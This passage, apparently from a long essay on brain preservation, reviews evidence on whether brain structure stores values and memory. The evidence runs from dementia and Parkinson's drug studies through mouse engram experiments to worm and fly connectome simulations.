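Strohminger and Nichols studied character change in a much larger group. They recruited 248 people, mostly spouses of patients, through online support groups. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages the prefrontal cortex and can make people dishonest, tactless and unfeeling. Another 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and the remaining 58, who served as the comparison group, had ALS, which mainly affects movement.

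Participants rated how much the patient had changed on 64 traits since the illness began. The researchers analysed the 15 traits that a separate group of raters had linked most closely to morality, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and the 15 linked least closely to it, such as humour, energy and curiosity. Participants also answered four questions about identity, including how far the patient still seemed "the same person underneath", on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers to that question averaged 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's disease and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia, although the three diseases disrupted daily life about equally.

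The researchers then fitted a statistical model to estimate how much each kind of change contributed to perceived identity change when the others were held constant. Moral change was by far the best predictor. When it rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary), perceived identity change rose by 0.73 standard deviations. The figure for language problems was 0.15, and those for memory loss, depression and the non-moral traits were close to zero.

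These results have some limitations. In the Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimate for memory loss was 0.28, which was not statistically significant, but with only 114 patients the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. The same relative rated both the patient's morals and the patient's identity, so a relative hurt by the patient's behaviour might have marked both down. The relatives were also recalling changes that had begun, on average, eight years earlier.

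Even so, the study is useful evidence about values, because it included direct questions about them. The patients' brains were active throughout, so continued activity does not protect a person's values when disease destroys the tissue. Patients could also lose many memories and keep their moral traits, and their families could still recognise them. So if a researcher won Hayworth's prize for decoding a memory, that would not show whether a map of synapses also preserves what the person cared about.

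Dementia also makes it harder to say which values a preserved brain should keep. Perfectly preserving the brain of someone late in frontotemporal dementia would preserve their altered character. Their earlier character would be recoverable only if the dead cells and broken connections had left enough traces to reconstruct it.

### Compulsions that come with a drug

Parkinson's disease kills cells that produce dopamine, a chemical signal involved in movement and reward. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the same receptors as dopamine. Some of these patients start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, which doctors call an impulse-control disorder.

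Estimates of how often this happens depend heavily on how researchers look for it. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, used a single item in a standard rating scale and found an impulse control disorder in 15.4% of 253 patients who took dopamine agonists and 6.9% of 217 who did not. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, used a dedicated questionnaire and found one in 12.7% of 613 patients and 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's. The risk rose with the dose of agonist.

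Other studies give higher figures. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson’s disease* further analyses the ICARUS study, in which between 26.5% and 29.3% of patients had such behaviours at any one time over two years. In a European survey, *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, about 45% of patients had at least one, a broad count that included binge eating (23.2%) and excessive devotion to hobbies (14.7%) as well as gambling (4.2%).

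The compulsion usually eases when doctors reduce the drug, according to the review *Progress of non‐motor symptoms in early‐onset Parkinson's disease*. Likewise, in the European survey, most of the behaviours were less common among people who had stopped taking agonists than among those still taking them. But recovery is not certain, and researchers have rarely followed it up. Kon, Ueno and colleagues (2018) tracked 148 patients for two years in *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, and they knew of only four earlier reports on how often the behaviours persist. Stopping the drug can also cause a withdrawal syndrome, which *Advances in the Therapeutic Use of Non-Ergot Dopamine Agonists* lists among the important long-term risks of these drugs.

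Suppose a man gambles every week while he takes the drug and loses interest when he stops. His wiring probably changed little in the weeks between, so a map of it might not show which man he was when he died. Write s for the brain's lasting structure and c for its chemical state. What he pursues depends on both:

V = g(s, c).

A record of s alone preserves V only if we can infer c from s, or if V is the same for every c consistent with s. We may be able to infer a good deal about the brain's own dopamine from s, because the cells that make dopamine and the receptors that detect it are physical structures that a careful enough record could include. But the dose of a prescribed drug comes from outside the brain, so unless the tissue holds traces of the drug, somebody would have to keep the man's medical notes along with his brain.

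It is less clear that the gambling is one of his values. By Song's 24-hour rule, the man on the drug and the man off it are behaviourally distinct. But if the urge disappears when he stops taking the drug, his lasting disposition is to gamble only when his dopamine receptors are strongly stimulated. Such dispositions differ between people, and the drug seems to act on differences that already exist. Most patients on these drugs never develop the disorder, and in the Spanish study those who did were more likely to have had an impulsive personality before they fell ill.

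Anyone who revived this man would have to choose his brain chemistry, and that choice would affect whether he gambled. AI developers make a similar choice when they restore a model's weights and decide which instructions to give it. The stored structure doesn't determine which state is authentic in either case. However, years of drug exposure might alter synapses, and a compulsion could then outlast the prescription. Cases in which symptoms persist after the drug is stopped are therefore the most informative, but researchers know the least about them.

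### Looking for personality in brain scans

If character depends on brain structure, we might expect brain scans to show a link between them. Avinun, Israel and colleagues looked for one in 1,107 university students in their 2020 paper, *Little evidence for associations between the Big Five personality traits*. The Big Five are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, the traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. The researchers used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to measure the thickness and surface area of the cortex, the volume of deeper regions, and the condition of the white matter, which carries signals over long distances.

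Avinun and colleagues found almost no links between personality and brain anatomy. Students who scored higher on conscientiousness differed slightly in the surface area of one fold of the temporal lobe, but no earlier study had found this link, and the researchers advised caution about it. Avinun told Medical Xpress (*Brain structure may not influence personality after all*, 2020) that it may be "too naïve" to expect simple links between the two. Chen and Canli (2022), in *Nothing to see here*, later combined published results and found no link that replicated.

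The Medical Xpress headline goes too far, because MRI cannot resolve most brain structure. Song estimates that the brain has 250 trillion synapses, which in a brain of 1.3 litres is nearly 200 million per cubic millimetre on average. A typical whole-brain scan shows no detail smaller than a block of about a cubic millimetre, and a measurement of cortical thickness averages over many such blocks. Learning could strengthen half the synapses in a block and weaken the other half without changing the thickness of the cortex. Similarly, two checkpoints of one AI model take up the same disk space whatever each has learned.

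The scans therefore show that nobody can read the Big Five from gross anatomy. They don't show whether synapses preserve those traits. They also don't support the view that synapses hold character, since we would expect the same null results if character depended mainly on hormones. The scans are compatible with EVR's case, because removing a region can wreck a trait even if the region is the same size in healthy people who differ in that trait.

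### From memory to personality

McKenzie and colleagues argue that preserving the brain's structure would preserve personality as well as long-term memory. They first cite evidence that neither requires continuous brain activity. Worms kept a learned behaviour after cryopreservation, and slices of rabbit hippocampus kept physical signs associated with memory. Surgical patients recovered from circulatory arrest, and some avalanche victims recovered after cold had stopped their hearts.

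McKenzie and colleagues then consider which structures store memories. People can recall a long-term memory in less than a second, using brain regions millimetres or centimetres apart. The researchers argue that only electrical signals running through the connectome, the brain's wiring, could link these regions so quickly. Ion channels, receptors and other molecules shape those signals, so the researchers would judge a preservation method by how much of the "biomolecule-annotated connectome" it keeps. This term means the wiring together with the molecules that determine how it works.

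Most of this argument is about memory. The worm experiment tested only whether a learned behaviour survived. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, co-written by a researcher who ran that experiment, acknowledges that no independent group has repeated it and that the worm has about 300 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human. It also treats as unresolved whether structure alone is enough to preserve memory, let alone personal identity. The surgical evidence comes from human patients, but Percy's team measured their thinking and memory far more directly than their character.

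The point about speed partly applies to values. People recoil from cruelty within a second too, so fast signals through the connectome presumably carry that reaction. But slower chemistry can determine how strong the reaction is, as dopamine drugs affect how tempting a bet feels, and some chemical signals travel outside synapses. The molecules in McKenzie's proposed record are therefore at least as important for character as for memory, and a wiring diagram alone would be a riskier record of someone's values than of their memories.

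Song links memory to character more generally in *Does preservation make sense before we know how to revive*, arguing that any long-term change in behaviour requires changed synapses. If so, a method that preserved synapses well enough would keep every value a person had learned, because learning to distrust strangers changes behaviour lastingly, just as learning a passphrase does. The argument is weaker for inborn temperament, which may depend partly on hormones and on how many receptors a cell makes. The genes that influence these would survive in well-fixed tissue, but they would not show how hormone and receptor levels had changed over the person's life.

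The claim that synapses store personality is therefore still largely an inference from memory research. It is a reasonable one, since evolution is unlikely to have built a wholly separate storage system for character. But the patients' cases support only the weaker claim that character depends on physical tissue and chemistry and probably does not need continuous activity. Even the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* predicts that scientists will understand how memories are stored long before they have a full theory of emotion and personality.

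Surgeons could strengthen the evidence by directly testing whether a person's character survives an interruption in brain activity, without waiting for anyone to revive a preserved brain. Before a planned circulatory arrest, they could ask relatives to rate the patient on the 64 traits that Strohminger and Nichols used, then ask again six months later. They would also need an EEG to confirm that brain activity had stopped, and a comparison group of ordinary heart patients.

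## Mouse memories that were blocked, recovered and given a new emotional value

Experiments on mice can test where in the brain a memory is stored, which the human cases leave open. Researchers can label the cells that are active while a mouse learns, switch them on again days later with light, and watch what the mouse does. With this technique, one laboratory turned mice's fear of a remembered place into attraction, and later brought back a memory that other mice could no longer recall by themselves.

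### Labelling a memory and switching it on

An engram is the lasting physical change that stores a particular memory, and the cells that carry it are called engram cells. To find these cells, neuroscientists use *c-fos*, a gene that neurons switch on briefly after strong activity. They inject a virus into the brains of specially bred mice. The virus carries the gene for channelrhodopsin, a protein that makes a neuron fire when blue light hits it. Only neurons that have switched on *c-fos* make this protein, and an antibiotic in the food stops even those from making it. The researchers remove the antibiotic, train the mice, and then restore it. Cells that were active while the antibiotic was absent keep the protein, and an optical fibre in the skull can later deliver light to them.

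The training is usually fear conditioning. A mouse explores an unfamiliar box and receives a few shocks to its feet. If it remembers, it freezes when put back in the box, and researchers measure the memory by how long it stays still. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* (Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi, 2017) describes an early success of the method, in which mice froze when researchers shone light on hippocampal cells that had been active during conditioning.

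The labels are imprecise. In some experiments the mice go without the antibiotic for two days before training, so some labelled cells may have responded to something other than the training. A label also marks a whole neuron, which has thousands of synapses, and *Distinct spatial distribution of potentiated dendritic spines* points out that the label gives little information about which of those synapses learning changed.

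### A memory the mice could not recall

Synapses need new proteins to stay strong for more than a few hours after learning. A mouse given a drug that blocks protein synthesis, such as anisomycin, immediately after training later seems to have forgotten what it learned. The usual explanation was that the memory had never stabilised. In 2015, Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT tested this by combining the drug with labelling.

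The researchers conditioned mice in one box and immediately injected them with either anisomycin or salt water. The next day, the drugged mice froze much less than the others back in the box. A day later, the researchers put both groups in a different box and shone light on the labelled cells of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Both groups froze to about the same extent, and stopped when the light went off. The day after that, the drugged mice still showed amnesia in the original box, so the light had evoked the memory without restoring their own ability to recall it.

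In the undrugged mice, the labelled engram cells had stronger synapses than their neighbours and more dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions on which most excitatory synapses sit. In the drugged mice, these differences were absent. But engram cells in the dentate gyrus were still more likely to connect to engram cells in CA3, the next region along the circuit, than to other CA3 cells, and this was equally true of both groups.

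The researchers also tested whether stimulating any set of labelled cells would make a mouse freeze. When they silenced CA1, a region further along the circuit, during training, the mice did not form the memory. Later, shining light on the labelled dentate gyrus cells did not make these mice freeze.

A mouse with a silenced CA1 and a mouse given anisomycin behave alike when they return to the box, because neither recalls the shocks. But they respond differently to the light, so their brains must differ physically. In the terms used for preserved brains, the drugged mouse's memory was preserved, although the mouse could not read it. Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2018), in *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*, call such memories silent. Failure to recall something is therefore weak evidence that the brain has lost it.

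This is encouraging for brain preservation, but unlike anyone working with a preserved brain, the researchers had labelled the right cells in advance and had a living mouse to turn the activity of those cells into behaviour.

### Connections or their strength

Three members of the MIT team, Michele Pignatelli, Tomás Ryan and Tonegawa, interpret the result in *What is memory?* (Poo, Pignatelli and colleagues, 2016), a collection of short essays. They propose that a memory's content lies in which engram cells connect to which, and that the strength of the synapses determines how easily ordinary cues can retrieve the memory. On this account, the right connections existed in the drugged mice but were too weak for the sight and smell of the box to activate them.

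If they are right, a map of connections that left out synapse sizes could still preserve a memory. It might preserve values less well, because whether someone keeps a promise depends partly on how readily a reminder brings the promise to mind, and the map would omit that.

Hoshiba and colleagues accept the finding but stress that the drugged mice did have amnesia, so the strengthening that the light bypassed is still crucial for natural recall. *Bridging neurobiological mechanisms and translational applications in cognitive science* describes later work that seems to conflict with the MIT finding that anisomycin left connectivity intact. Researchers labelled the synapses between engram cells directly and found that the drug stopped new ones from forming.

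The two results may be compatible. The MIT team measured how often one cell could excite another, not how many synapses joined them or when those synapses formed. If many of the cells were connected before training, blocking new synapses would not have disconnected them. Imaging has found such earlier connections between CA3 and CA1, though the MIT team recorded from a different part of the circuit.

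### Turning fear into attraction

Tonegawa's laboratory had already used the same labelling method to change how mice responded to a memory. In *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, Redondo, Kim and colleagues (2014) asked where the brain stores a memory's valence, meaning whether the memory is good or bad for the animal. They labelled cells in either the dentate gyrus or the basolateral amygdala, a region that helps to produce both fear and attraction. While the labelling was active, some male mice received foot shocks and others spent two hours with a female.

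To measure valence, the researchers put each mouse in a long box with a zone at either end. During the test periods, the light came on whenever the mouse entered one of the zones. For mice with a fear memory, this was the zone they had initially preferred, and for mice with a reward memory, it was the one they had liked less. Two days after training, mice with a fear memory avoided the light and those with a reward memory sought it out, whichever brain region held the labelled cells.

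Two days later the researchers tried to reverse the memory's emotional value. In mice with a fear memory, they switched on the labelled cells for 12 minutes while each mouse was with two females. They tested the mice again after another two days. Mice labelled in the dentate gyrus had lost much of their earlier aversion to the light and now sought it out, but mice labelled in the amygdala still avoided it. In the reverse experiment, the researchers reactivated a reward memory during foot shocks. Afterwards, mice avoided light on the dentate gyrus cells but were still attracted to light on the amygdala cells.

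Mice that received light to the dentate gyrus without females present kept their fear, so light alone did not cause the switch. The change also extended beyond the artificial test. The researchers returned mice to the box where they had been shocked, for the first time since the shocks. Those whose dentate gyrus memory had been paired with females froze less and spent more time sniffing around.

Redondo and colleagues found that before the switch, stimulating the dentate gyrus cells tended to reactivate the amygdala cells that had been active in the original training. After the switch, the same stimulation reactivated fewer of those cells, although about as many amygdala cells responded in total. The researchers infer that the place memory had become linked to a different group of amygdala cells.

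The amygdala cells may be unable to switch valence because their types are fixed. According to the review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, cells towards the front of the basolateral amygdala encode negative valence, cells towards the back encode positive valence, and the two groups express different genes. The same dentate gyrus cells can link to either group.

### How close this comes to a value

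The experiment separates a memory's content from its valence. The dentate gyrus cells represented the same place throughout, but the response they evoked changed from avoidance to approach. A record of only which dentate gyrus cells belonged to the memory would be identical before and after the switch, so it could not show whether the mouse feared the place or liked it. To preserve that difference, a record would also need the pathway from those cells to the amygdala and some indication of what the amygdala cells do.

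This assumes that the dentate gyrus itself is neutral, which is uncertain. *Hippocampal cells segregate positive and negative engrams* (Shpokayte, McKissick and colleagues, 2022) reports separate groups of cells for good and bad memories in the hippocampus. The review treats it as an open question whether the dentate gyrus has such groups too. If it does, a list of its active cells might reveal something about valence.

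What changed in these mice was also not quite a value in the sense used for people. Suppose a mouse chooses between places according to what it expects to find there:

worth of a place = Σ p(outcome | place) × u(outcome),

where p is how likely the mouse thinks each outcome is, u is how much it wants that outcome, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. The 12 minutes with females changed what the place led the mouse to expect, which is p. The researchers had no reason to think that the mouse minded shocks any less or wanted females any more, so u probably stayed the same. A person who stops going to a restaurant after a bout of food poisoning has likewise changed their expectations but not their values.

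On this reading, the amygdala cells that resisted the switch are closer to a mouse's values than the dentate gyrus cells that allowed it, because the amygdala cells help determine what counts as good or bad for the animal. This is an interpretation of the experiment, which did not measure what the mice wanted separately from what they expected. A mouse might also come to like a place for its own sake.

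A mouse's u is still far from what we usually mean by a person's values. Some human attachments and fears, such as a fear of dogs after a bite, probably form the way the mice's did. But an honest person is honest with strangers and in new situations, and may be honest even when it hurts them. Nobody has labelled the cells behind a disposition that general. The mice's responses also came from minutes or hours of training, and the researchers followed them for little more than a week.

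The method could still help test preservation. Researchers could preserve the brains of some mice with the original fear and of others after the switch, then ask a colleague who doesn't know which is which to sort them. Success would show that someone can read a learned preference from fixed tissue, which is closer to reading values than decoding a neutral memory is.

### Erasing a skill by shrinking synapses

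The MIT experiments acted on whole cells, while Akiko Hayashi-Takagi, Haruo Kasai and colleagues at the University of Tokyo acted on individual synapses in *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex* (2015). They designed a protein that gathers in new or recently enlarged spines and shrinks them when blue light hits it.

The researchers trained mice to stay on a rotating rod, which enlarged some spines in the motor cortex and created others. Light on the motor cortex then shrank these labelled spines, and the mice lost the improvement they had gained from training. When the labelled spines came from learning a different movement task, shrinking them left the rod skill intact. The loss therefore depended on which spines shrank, not on general damage to the motor cortex.

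The University of Tokyo's *Labeling and erasing synaptic memory traces in the brain* (2015) adds that the affected spines were densely packed in only 10–20% of the neurons. Hoshiba and colleagues, who include Hayashi-Takagi, report that the two movement tasks shared many more cells than synapses. Someone with only a record of which cells took part might therefore confuse two skills that they could tell apart with a record of synapses.

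*The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory* notes that light disrupted the skill when delivered immediately or one day after training, but not two days after. The researchers' explanation is that by the second day the labels marked spines that had grown spontaneously rather than through learning. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about a new skill than about one an animal has had for months.

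The Tokyo result may be compatible with the MIT result, even though weak synapses left a fear memory intact at MIT and shrunken ones disrupted a skill in Tokyo. The Tokyo team measured performance, and a mouse that couldn't perform may still have had the skill in a form it couldn't use, as the drugged mice had their fear. Hoshiba and colleagues report that when mice retrained on the rod after the light treatment, the same subset of spines tended to grow again. This hints that the skill survived, but the demands of the task itself could also have steered the learning back to those spines.

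### Engram wiring under the electron microscope

Recordings and light microscopes sample only some of the connections between engram cells. Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined these connections in much finer detail in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*. They conditioned mice to fear a box and labelled the active cells with an enzyme that shows up under an electron microscope. A week later they imaged blocks of CA1, each about a twentieth of a millimetre across and containing around 200,000 synapses, and used AI software to trace the fibres arriving from CA3.

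Labelled CA3 cells did not connect preferentially to labelled CA1 cells. About 85% of the contacts from labelled fibres were with unlabelled cells, and the pattern for unlabelled fibres was similar. This contradicts the prediction from Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that cells which are active together strengthen their connections to each other.

A fibre usually contacts one spine at each of its swellings, or boutons, but some boutons contact several spines at once. These multi-synaptic boutons were about 1.6 times as common on labelled fibres as on unlabelled ones. Of those on labelled fibres, 26% contacted more than two spines, compared with 11% on unlabelled fibres. Spines receiving input from labelled fibres were also about 1.3 times as large as others, whether or not the receiving cell carried a label. Labelled fibres showed no increase in multi-synaptic boutons in mice that had explored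 the box without shocks.

Other researchers disagree about both findings. *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams* describes an experiment on the same circuit in which fear conditioning produced larger and denser synapses specifically where CA3 engram cells met CA1 engram cells. *GRASPing experience-dependent protein expression signatures enriched for hippocampal engram cell synapses* cites imaging of living mice in which future engram cells in the two regions were preferentially connected before training and formed more synapses with each other afterwards. Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1*, found fewer complex boutons after fear conditioning, whereas Uytiepo and colleagues found more on labelled fibres.

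Differences in method could explain some of this disagreement. Different techniques label different sets of cells, and Uytiepo's team had only three conditioned mice and two comparison mice, although each provided many synapses. If engram cells form a tightly connected group, a researcher trying to decode a preserved brain might find a memory by searching a wiring map for such groups. If Uytiepo's team is right, that search would miss the memory, and the researcher would do better to look for enlarged and branching contacts. Even those would show only that a fibre had taken part in learning, not what the mouse had learned.

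### Is the case for synapses proven?

In the introduction to the 2016 collection, Mu-ming Poo writes of a "clear consensus on where the memory engram is stored", namely in groups of synapses that learning activates or creates. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019), Abraham, Jones and Glanzman found that neuroscientists still lacked conclusive proof of this. They accept that most of the evidence favours synapses, and see little sign that any other mechanism could store long-term memories by itself, especially in mammals, but they doubt that anyone has shown synaptic change to be the whole explanation.

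They judge the evidence by four tests. Learning should produce detectable changes in synapses, and it does. Preventing those changes should prevent learning, and this has the most evidence. Reversing them should erase the memory, as it seemed to in the Tokyo experiment. Finally, making the same changes in an animal that has never had the experience should give it the memory, but there is very little evidence for this. The nearest attempt restored a fear that the animals had already learned and the researchers had then suppressed by weakening synapses.

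The missing fourth test matters most for restoring a mind. The first three could all succeed even if a memory required something else in addition to synapses. Anyone who built a copy of a brain from a record of its synapses would be relying on those synapses being sufficient.

Some researchers think the information lies inside neurons, in RNA or in chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes a cell uses. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson, 2026) reviews the evidence for this view. Flatworms appear to keep a memory after they lose their heads and grow new ones, and some insects keep one through metamorphosis, which breaks down much of their original wiring. Researchers have also reported transferring simple memories between sea slugs, apparently through RNA. But these results concern simple memories, mostly in invertebrates, and nobody has established how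 a neuron would store such a memory in its molecules and retrieve it.

Mace and colleagues also count the MIT amnesia experiment as evidence for molecular storage, because the memory survived without stronger synapses. The MIT team took the same result as evidence for storage in connectivity. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the light switched on whole cells with both their molecules and their connections in place. Mace and colleagues suggest that brains may store memories in several forms at once.

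In a different molecular account, memory is stored at the synapse, and something must maintain it there because the synapse's proteins soon break down. One candidate is PKMζ, an enzyme that keeps strengthened synapses strong. Abraham and colleagues report that animals lost established memories on a range of tasks when researchers interfered with it. But mice bred without the enzyme can still learn, which made many neuroscientists doubt its importance.

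In 2024, Todd Sacktor, André Fenton and colleagues proposed that PKMζ works with a second protein, KIBRA, which anchors it at the synapses that learning has strengthened. Each molecule eventually breaks down, but new ones replace it in the pair, so the synapse stays strong. Drugs that stopped the two proteins from binding erased memories in normal mice, including memories a month old. The drugs did not erase memories in mice without PKMζ, which suggests that those mice rely on a substitute and that the drugs were not damaging memory in general.

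### What a preserved brain would have to contain

The accounts make different demands on a preserved brain, and fixation meets some of them more certainly than others.

| Where the memory lies | What the brain must still contain | How well fixation keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| In the connections alone | Which cells connect to which | Researchers can trace fibres to synapses in samples from the best pig brains |
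| In connections and their strength | The size of each synapse, or another sign of its strength | Electron microscope images show synapse size |
| At synapses, held there by KIBRA and PKMζ | Those proteins at each synapse, or something that reveals how strong they kept it | Chemistry suggests that proteins stay in place, but ordinary images do not identify them |
| Inside the neurons | RNA or the marks on DNA, cell by cell | Song expects nucleic acids to survive, but nobody knows which details would matter |

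The KIBRA account adds less to the list of information that has to survive than it might seem to, because a synapse's size may indicate how strong the two proteins kept it. Storage inside neurons would be a more serious problem, because a map of the wiring might not show it at all.

The uncertainty therefore matters more to someone who plans to scan a brain and discard it than to someone who keeps the tissue. A well-fixed brain may meet the requirement in every row of the table, and its keepers can wait for neuroscientists to settle the dispute, on which the 312 surveyed were divided. A scan contains only what its makers chose to record. A scan of one of Redondo's mice could trace the connections from the memory of a place to a cell in the amygdala but omit which genes that cell used. Nobody could then tell whether the place had frightened or attracted the mouse, unless the cell's other connections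 showed which.

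## Predicting behaviour from the wiring of the worm and the fly

A scan can include every connection in a brain and still omit something that matters, such as which genes a cell uses. Neuroscientists can test how serious such gaps are in the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, whose wiring they have mapped. They can use the map to simulate the brain, predict what a neuron or the whole animal will do, and check the prediction on living animals.

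### The worm's map and its signals

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete map of how those neurons connect, which they assembled from electron microscope images of several worms. They could combine images from different worms because each neuron has a recognisable counterpart in every other worm. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, the connections are also much the same from worm to worm.

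In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well this wiring predicts the worm's signals. They bred worms whose neurons respond to light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron with a brief pulse and watched the others. Across 113 worms they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs (6%), stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second, either directly or through other cells.

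The researchers then built a simulation from the connectome, using synapse counts to set the strength of each connection and gene activity to guess whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs for which the simulation predicted a large response tended to show larger measured responses, but the agreement over all the pairs was poor. The usual measure of fit, R², equals 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

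Some of this mismatch could come from wrong guesses about the strengths and signs of the connections, so Randi and colleagues had a computer find the values that best fitted their measurements, using only connections on the map. The fit improved but stayed poor. Their simulation also simplified how neurons behave, and their worms were more sluggish than normal ones. But the measurements alone showed a mismatch, because many pairs of neurons joined by a synapse had no detectable signal between them.

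### Signals that travel outside synapses

Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate without synapses. They release neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that drift through the surrounding fluid until they meet a cell with a matching receptor. A wiring map does not show these signals, because nothing visible joins the two cells.

To measure their effect, the researchers repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lacked a protein needed to release neuropeptides and some other chemicals in this way. Fewer pairs of neurons responded to each other in the mutants, and the responses matched the wiring somewhat better. One neuron, called RID, has only a few weak outgoing connections, but stimulating it in normal worms strongly activated three types of neuron, although the simulation had predicted no response. Those responses were weak or absent in the mutants.

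The team found 53 pairs of neurons that communicated in normal worms but not in mutants, and considers this a minimum. Some of the signals arrived in less than a second, about as fast as ordinary signals, although neuroscientists had mainly thought of neuropeptides as slowly adjusting how excitable a cell is.

A preserved brain might still contain much of this information. In most of the 53 pairs, one cell expressed a gene for a neuropeptide and the other expressed a gene for its receptor, so someone who knew which genes each cell expressed could have predicted many of the links. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps this second network for the whole worm. Fixation should keep the receptors in place, but ordinary electron microscope images would not identify them.

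Neuropeptides may also matter less for fast signalling in people. Randi and colleagues point out that signalling by drifting chemicals suits a very small animal, and that a larger brain might limit its speed and reach.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly's brain is far larger, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. The FlyWire Consortium completed a map of one adult female's brain in 2024, and Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned that map into a simulation in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*.

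The simulation used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, one of the simplest models of a neuron. Each simulated neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of every neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them, and the change then leaks away. A neuron that reaches −45 millivolts fires, and its voltage resets.

The connectome supplied the connections and synapse counts. Other software predicted which chemical transmitter each neuron releases, which indicates whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. Most of the physical constants came from earlier work on flies. The researchers set only one number themselves, the effect of a single synapse, at 0.275 millivolts. At that value, a resting neuron needs at least 26 excitatory inputs close together in time before it fires.

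When the simulated sugar-sensing neurons were switched on, the signal reached MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis (its feeding tube) towards food. After the connection strengths were randomly shuffled, this happened in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the real wiring.

In the largest test, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and checked whether each type made the proboscis lift. The simulation had predicted that 11 types would do so, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but four of them did. The predictions were therefore 95% accurate, but because 92 of the 106 types had no effect, always predicting "no effect" would have been 87% accurate. Of all 164 predictions that the team tested, 91% were correct, or 84% if this screen is excluded.

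Some of the successful predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. In the simulation, these neurons inhibited feeding. When the team activated them in hungry flies offered weak sugar water, fewer flies extended the proboscis.

The model does poorly on circuits that work by releasing a cell from constant inhibition, because all its simulated neurons are silent until something excites them. It also omits neuropeptides, and it wrongly predicted that a cell type called Usnea would play no part in extending the proboscis. When the researchers disrupted neuropeptide production in Usnea cells, flies behaved much as they did when those cells were silenced, which suggests that Usnea works through neuropeptides, a kind of signal the map leaves out.

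The simulation also leaves out hunger, so the simulated fly responds to sugar the same way every time, while a real fly's response depends on whether it has eaten. The wiring was enough to predict which tastes lead to feeding, but not how much a fly wants to eat at a given moment.

### Training the settings that the map leaves out

Shiu's team gave every neuron the same properties. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues instead used machine learning to find settings for different types of cell. Their model of the motion-detecting part of the visual system had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

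The connectome determined which cells connected and through how many synapses, and data on gene activity determined which connections were excitatory. That left 734 unknown numbers: the response speed and resting voltage of each cell type, and the strength of a synapse between each pair of connected types. The researchers fitted these numbers by training the network to estimate motion in film clips, without using any recordings from real neurons.

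They then compared the trained networks with the results of 26 earlier studies. Neuroscientists had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to light getting brighter or dimmer. The typical prediction across the trained networks was right for all 32, and the network that was best at the task was right for 30. The networks also correctly predicted that cells called T4 and T5 detect the direction of motion.

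Both the wiring and the training were necessary. Networks with the real wiring and random cell settings predicted responses to brightness well but predicted direction poorly. Trained networks with only a coarse map of which cell types connect predicted neural activity poorly. The method also requires knowing what the circuit is for. That is easy enough for motion detection, but nobody could write a training task for the circuits behind a person's loyalties without already knowing a great deal about them.

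### The virtual fly of 2026

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the work more modestly. The team joined Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's visual model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints.

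Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. Software then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Controllers already trained to imitate real flies carry out the movements. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and describes the visual activity as somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

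*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video is therefore weak evidence about the brain model. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn commands into coordinated steps, and Eon's system simulates none of them. According to the critique, the result would look much the same if the connectome were replaced by a short script that made the fly groom if there was dust, eat if there was sugar, and otherwise walk. This objection seems right, but it applies to the video and not to Shiu's separate tests on living flies.

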